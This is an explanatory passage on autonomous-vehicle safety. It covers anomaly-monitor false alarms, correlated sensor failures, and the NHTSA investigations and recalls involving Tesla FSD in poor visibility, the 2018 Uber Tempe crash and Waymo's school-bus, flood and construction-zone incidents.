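Unfamiliar objects are common in anomaly benchmarks and rare on the road, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose an unfamiliar input appears in one frame in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these frames but also raises an alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In a million frames, or about nine hours at 30 frames a second, the result would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
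|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar frames | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary frames | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The monitor raises about 100 false alarms for every true one, or 18 alarms a minute. In general, if a share $\pi$ of frames is unfamiliar, $R$ is the share of these that the monitor catches and $F$ is its false-alarm rate, then

$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true alarms}} = \frac{F\,(1-\pi)}{R\,\pi}.$$

To raise one false alarm for every true alarm, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%. A stricter threshold could achieve this, but the monitor would also miss more unfamiliar inputs.

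A developer can instead require an alarm in three successive frames. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the car would get only one such false alarm about every nine hours. But a strange shadow that triggers the monitor in one frame will probably trigger it again in the next. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the car still gets about 87 separate false alarms an hour that last at least three frames.

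The right threshold also depends on how the car responds. With the numbers in the table, slowing down is worthwhile only if the harm it prevents in a true case is more than about 105 times the harm of a needless slowdown. Easing off the accelerator might meet this condition, but emergency braking on a motorway probably wouldn't. A car can therefore use a low threshold for saving a clip or slowing gently, and require stronger evidence, such as agreement from a second sensor, before it brakes hard.

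### When two sensors miss the same object

A channel is a sensor together with the software that interprets its data. If two channels each miss one object in 10,000 and their misses are independent, they jointly miss

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}.$$

Anything that makes both channels fail on the same object raises this rate. The table keeps each channel's overall miss rate at one in 10,000, with invented assumptions about what the channels share:

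| Shared cause | Assumption | Objects that both channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | All misses are independent | 1 in 100 million |
| Fog | Fog affects 1% of encounters and causes half of each channel's misses | 1 in 4 million |
| Labels | Shared label errors cause 1% of misses | 1 in 1 million |
| Training data | Objects absent from both training sets cause 10% of misses | 1 in 100,000 |

In the fog case, each channel misses one object in 200 when there is fog. The rate at which both channels miss the same object rises 25-fold, even though they still fail independently within the fog. If missing training data makes the channels share 10% of their misses, the second channel reduces misses only tenfold instead of 10,000-fold.

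Shared labels can cause the camera and lidar channels to miss the same people. When people draw boxes on camera images and software copies them to the lidar data, anyone the labellers overlooked is treated as background in training both channels. A test that uses the same labels won't record that person as missed either, so the two channels can appear more independent than they are.

To confirm a joint miss rate of one in 100 million directly, a tester would need about 300 million encounters without a joint miss. It takes fewer encounters to measure how often the lidar channel also misses objects that the camera channel missed. About a million encounters should yield 100 camera misses. If the lidar channel detected all 100 objects, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on its miss rate for such objects, and so a limit of about three joint misses per million encounters. This is a much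 weaker claim than one in 100 million, but it doesn't assume that the channels fail independently. The tester has to identify the objects from a source other than the two channels.

The gain also depends on how the car combines the channels. If it brakes when either channel reports an object, it misses few objects but brakes for false alarms from both. If it brakes only when both report one, it brakes for fewer false alarms but fails to brake for about two objects in 10,000, twice as many as with one channel.

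### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

A car needs cameras because radar and lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light. Leaving out the other sensors makes each car cheaper and simpler, so a manufacturer can collect images from more cars. Engineers also don't have to decide which sensor to trust when radar indicates an obstacle under a bridge but the camera shows an empty road.

In a post quoted in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla also argued that its cars together drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so its system can react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". The mileage makes it more likely that some car will record a rare situation, but the network can learn from that recording only if the fleet's software flags it.

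Better image processing can also make cameras more useful in difficult light. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla stated that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. Even if that is true, image processing cannot recover light that fog kept from reaching the camera.

Radar is a more useful addition than lidar in fog and dust, because radio waves pass through them much better than visible light does. Radar also measures relative speed directly, but its image is coarse, and it can have trouble telling a stopped car from metal objects beside the road. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but fog and snow scatter that light. The lidar system tested by Lambertenghi and colleagues lost detections in simulated fog.

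Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes Tesla's camera-only cars as essentially blind in glare, fog or dust. This overstates the problem in light fog, where most of the light from an object 50 m away can still reach the camera. The case for radar is that a car must also detect obstacles in dense fog, at least until it has slowed down and left the road. But adding radar may not help with an overturned lorry if neither the radar network nor the camera network was trained on one.

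### The investigation of Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. The US road safety agency NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras' view is too poor and warns the driver in time. The monitor meant to do this, which Tesla calls a degradation detection system, dates from mid-2021, when Tesla began switching from cameras with radar to cameras alone.

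NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report published by Malay Mail, explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

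The upgraded investigation covers the estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. In its opening filing, NHTSA lists nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes it had reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes the agency identified from Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

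Beyond these findings about individual crashes, NHTSA alleges more broadly that the monitor fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly, both as first released and after an update. In the filing, NHTSA describes this as a concern based on the data, and it had not concluded that the cars have a defect.

Tesla started developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update, if installed, might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

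The number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla said limits in its internal data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period, and is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. No one can calculate a crash rate without knowing how far the cars drove with FSD engaged in poor visibility. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate fog from clear weather.

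In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for much of the information an assessor needs to judge a monitor. It requested the alarm thresholds, the counts of true alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, alert the driver and disengage, and whether changes meant to reduce needless braking had increased missed detections.

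NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It asked whether public statements, such as Tesla's claim that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions, match what the system can do. Finally, it requested material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. It isn't clear from the title what Tesla concluded.

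Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those about the radar document, photon counting, alerts and needless braking. The answer about training data and error counts was still due on 12 August. After a separate crash on 13 October, Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way and listed no recall resulting from it.

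In November 2026 Tesla began releasing FSD version 15. According to the release notes published by Teslarati, this version improves the rate of critical interventions 25-fold and handles speed better in bad weather. An overall intervention rate doesn't measure how often the monitor fails to detect fog or how much time the driver has to respond after an alert.

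## Tracing failures on the road to their causes

NHTSA began its Tesla investigation with a suspected cause, the software meant to detect poor visibility. For most failures on the road, investigators have no suspected cause at the start. A video may show a car driving past a stopped school bus, but it can't show whether the sensors missed the bus's lights, the network misclassified the bus as a lorry, or the planning software sent the car past a bus that had been correctly recognised. Recording more school buses might help with the misclassification but would probably not fix the planning error.

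### Six questions for a failed drive

An investigator can follow the information from the sensors to the wheels and ask six questions on the way:

| Question | Where to look | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors register the object? | Raw camera, lidar and radar data | Low sun hides the flashing lights |
| Did the network classify it correctly? | Detections, compared with labels that people add afterwards | A bus gets the label "lorry" |
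| Did the classification stay stable? | Tracking output, frame by frame | A cyclist vanishes and reappears |
| Did the system understand the situation? | Predicted paths and the traffic rules it applied | It detects the bus but not the duty to stop |
| Did it plan the right action? | The options the planner weighed | It slows for a danger, then drives on |
| Did a person make things worse? | Messages, video and control inputs, with times | A remote worker gives a wrong answer |

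The first "no" may not be the cause, because an early error can be harmless, as with the unfamiliar sign that also required stopping, and several stages can fail in one drive. Replaying the recording helps to separate these errors. The investigator corrects one stage's output, for instance by giving the bus its proper label, and reruns the later stages. If the car now stops, the failure depended on the wrong label. If it still drives on, a later fault was enough to cause the failure. An end-to-end network may have no label to correct, so the investigator has to change the input instead, perhaps by brightening the bus's lights in the recording, and check whether the planned path changes.

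Knowing which stage failed doesn't explain why it failed. A system can assign a wrong label because of missing training examples, errors in the training labels, a dirty lens or a software change. To test whether missing examples were to blame, a developer could retrain one copy of the network with examples of the missing kind and another with the same number of ordinary scenes, then compare both on encounters that neither has seen. Only the company can run that experiment, since outsiders usually have just a video, some traffic citations and the company's explanation.

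### The Tempe crash of 2018

Investigators did get the car's internal records for one early crash. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, published its report in November 2019.

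Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 m away and travelling at roughly 45 mph (72 km/h). According to the stopping-distance formula from the stop sign simulations, the car could have stopped in less than 50 m on dry asphalt.

The software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't use her movement to detect that she was crossing. Uber's developers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so even a stable and correct label might not have saved her. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it to delay emergency action for one second in case of a false alarm. The safety driver had been looking at her phone.

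The NTSB gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Of the six stages, only sensing worked. Even if the classification had been correct and stable, three faults would have remained: the system's failure to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk, the one-second delay, and the driver's inattention.

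### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

The Waymo cases are harder to trace because the company still holds most of the evidence. All 50 American states require traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside such a bus, and then drove around its front and along its left side. The car passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation that October.

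Waymo gives its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. A long-standing feature keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

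The violations continued. The Austin school district had counted 19 by 20 November, when it asked Waymo to suspend driving while students board and leave buses. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district told NHTSA five incidents had happened in November after the company announced its updates. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo introduced it gradually. The gradual rollout can't explain the 20th citation, which CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) dates to 1 December, unless the violation itself was older.

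On 10 December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. The remedy was the November update, so no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo also worked with the Austin district to record buses in various light patterns and conditions, the kind of staged collection described earlier.

On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, a Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus and was the first vehicle to stop. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The school district reported another Waymo violation two days later.

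In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, RQ26006, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of school bus incidents as confidential but said most occurred after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

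A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the violation rate fell considerably, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Waymo's reply doesn't account for unrecorded violations. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation, and many buses have no enforcement cameras. Still, the incidents after the fix show that the November update didn't end the problem.

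### Why this doesn't prove that data were missing

The public record doesn't show whether Waymo had too few school buses in its training data.

If Waymo's explanation is right, the software had recognised the bus as a priority vehicle and therefore applied the rule against blocking such vehicles. The failure then belongs under the fourth question, since the car misjudged who was waiting for whom, and it began with a change to the prediction method rather than with an unfamiliar object.

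This fault probably does not explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Austin district alone had counted 20 by 1 December, so at least eight remain unexplained. The Atlanta schools counted six incidents "since May", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause, but "since May" may only mean that the schools began counting then.

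Koopman objects in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down, so they don't fit the explanation that the car waited and then drove on. Those cars may have failed to detect the bus or its lights, or detected both and not applied the rule. In a second post, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he says he would expect end-to-end learning to have trouble with rare situations that have unusual rules, because a stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a post. He presents this as a topic for discussion, not a finding.

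The recording session in Austin suggests that Waymo wanted better data on bus lights, but it doesn't show that a lack of such data caused the earlier violations. Even a later improvement wouldn't show this, because Waymo was also changing other parts of the software.

In the January case, the car stopped, so it had evidently detected something that called for stopping. It then sent a query to a worker, either because it was unsure about the signals or because its designers require confirmation in such cases, and the worker answered incorrectly. More training images wouldn't have corrected that answer, although a more confident network might not have sent the query. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the worker could see, or why the car accepted a "No" while the stop arms were still extended in front of it. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

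A company can reduce the risk before it knows what caused a failure. Koopman argues that once the violations kept happening, Waymo should have taken school buses out of its operational design domain, for example by avoiding known bus stops at the scheduled times, until it could prove that its cars handled school buses.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Waymo did something like this for floods. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, the company barred its cars from driving when and where fast roads had a higher risk of flooding, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its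 cars were entering flooded streets, so the initial restrictions may have been too narrow.

This is the clearest of the Waymo cases because the company itself says the car detected the danger, so the fault lies in what the car did next. Still, the report describes the lane as "potentially" untraversable, which leaves some room for a perception problem. Water hides the road under it, so a camera or lidar may detect a flood but not whether it is 5 cm or 50 cm deep. If the software couldn't determine the depth, the planner should have stopped the car. Training on thousands more pictures of flooded roads wouldn't change a planner that is set to slow down instead.

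The construction-zone recall covers several kinds of failure. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned roadworks on the freeway. Waymo says that these cars did not recognise the signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these incidents to the cars wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first cause is a planning error and the second a recognition error, but the report doesn't specify which cause or causes applied to each car.

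The cars also failed in groups, with five of the Phoenix events on one day and all seven California events on another. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so the 13 events provide much less evidence than 13 independent trials would.

Waymo's remedy covered nearly every stage at once. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, made the cars slow down in uncertain situations, added information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. All the cars had the new software by 29 June. On 5 November, three of them entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, according to the Associated Press'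 *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), and Waymo suspended freeway driving elsewhere too.

Changing everything at once is a sensible way to get safe cars back on the road, but it makes the next failure harder to diagnose. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the three cars in November missed the closure again or detected it but prioritized something else. The software probably recognized the patrol cars, but it also had to infer that several of them together meant traffic behind should stay back. The public accounts don't show whether it did.

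### Waymo's crash rate

Over the same period, Waymo has reported far fewer crashes than human drivers. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives the company's latest figures as 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. In late 2025, Waymo claimed a 92% reduction for pedestrians, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

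Such a figure compares two rates,

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{r_W}{r_H},$$

where $r_W$ is Waymo's number of crashes per million miles and $r_H$ an estimate for human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. With the 0.67 injury crashes per million miles that Waymo reports, a reduction of 82% implies a human rate of about 3.7.

The human crash rate is the uncertain part of the comparison, because people don't report every minor crash to the police. Someone has to estimate how many are missing, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look better. The roads also have to match, because city streets have more crashes per mile than freeways. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 180 injury crashes over 271 million miles, enough to limit the effect of chance to around 15% either way. The human estimate would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear, so its cars very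 probably have fewer injury crashes, even if the reduction isn't exactly 82%.

NPR reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. The falling rate alone doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

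Koopman objects that most of the miles were driven with older software, so they can't show how safe the current version is. The August 2025 release supports him, if Waymo's account of it is right, because the update made the cars worse at something they had been able to do. The crash rate should soon rise noticeably if an update makes the cars worse at driving in general, but it might not if the update affects only their behaviour around school buses.

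### How both can be true

Suppose Waymo's fleet drives 2 million miles a week, as NHTSA estimated in 2025, and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or 1.34 a week. Suppose also, using invented rates, that the cars meet a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, pass one in 20 of them illegally, and injure someone in one of every 1,000 illegal passes. That makes 400 encounters and 20 violations a week, but one injury in about 50 weeks. The violations would add 1.5% to the weekly number of injury crashes, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

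Even if the cars passed every bus, the total would rise only to 1.74 injury crashes a week, or 0.87 per million miles, still 77% below the implied human rate. A fleet could break this law at every opportunity and keep an excellent crash record, because the situation is rare and most violations cause no harm. Many other rare situations would be just as hard to find in an average.

Judging how Waymo's cars behave around school buses requires the number of violations per encounter, both for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. Koopman made a rough comparison per vehicle instead, using Austin's figures. He divided 24 violations by a local fleet of 200 Waymo cars, which gives 12%, and estimated about 1% for human drivers. This probably overstates the difference, because a robotaxi drives more than a private car and so meets more buses. Waymo's roughly 3,000 vehicles drive 2 million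 miles a week, or about 650 miles each. If a private car covers 220 miles a week, adjusting for mileage lowers the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate from 12 to about 4. That is still well above 1, but it is based on few violations and on guesses about mileage.

Waymo said in December 2025 that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Before deciding on the recall, its Safety Board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses, but the recall report doesn't give that rate or the rate for Waymo's cars.
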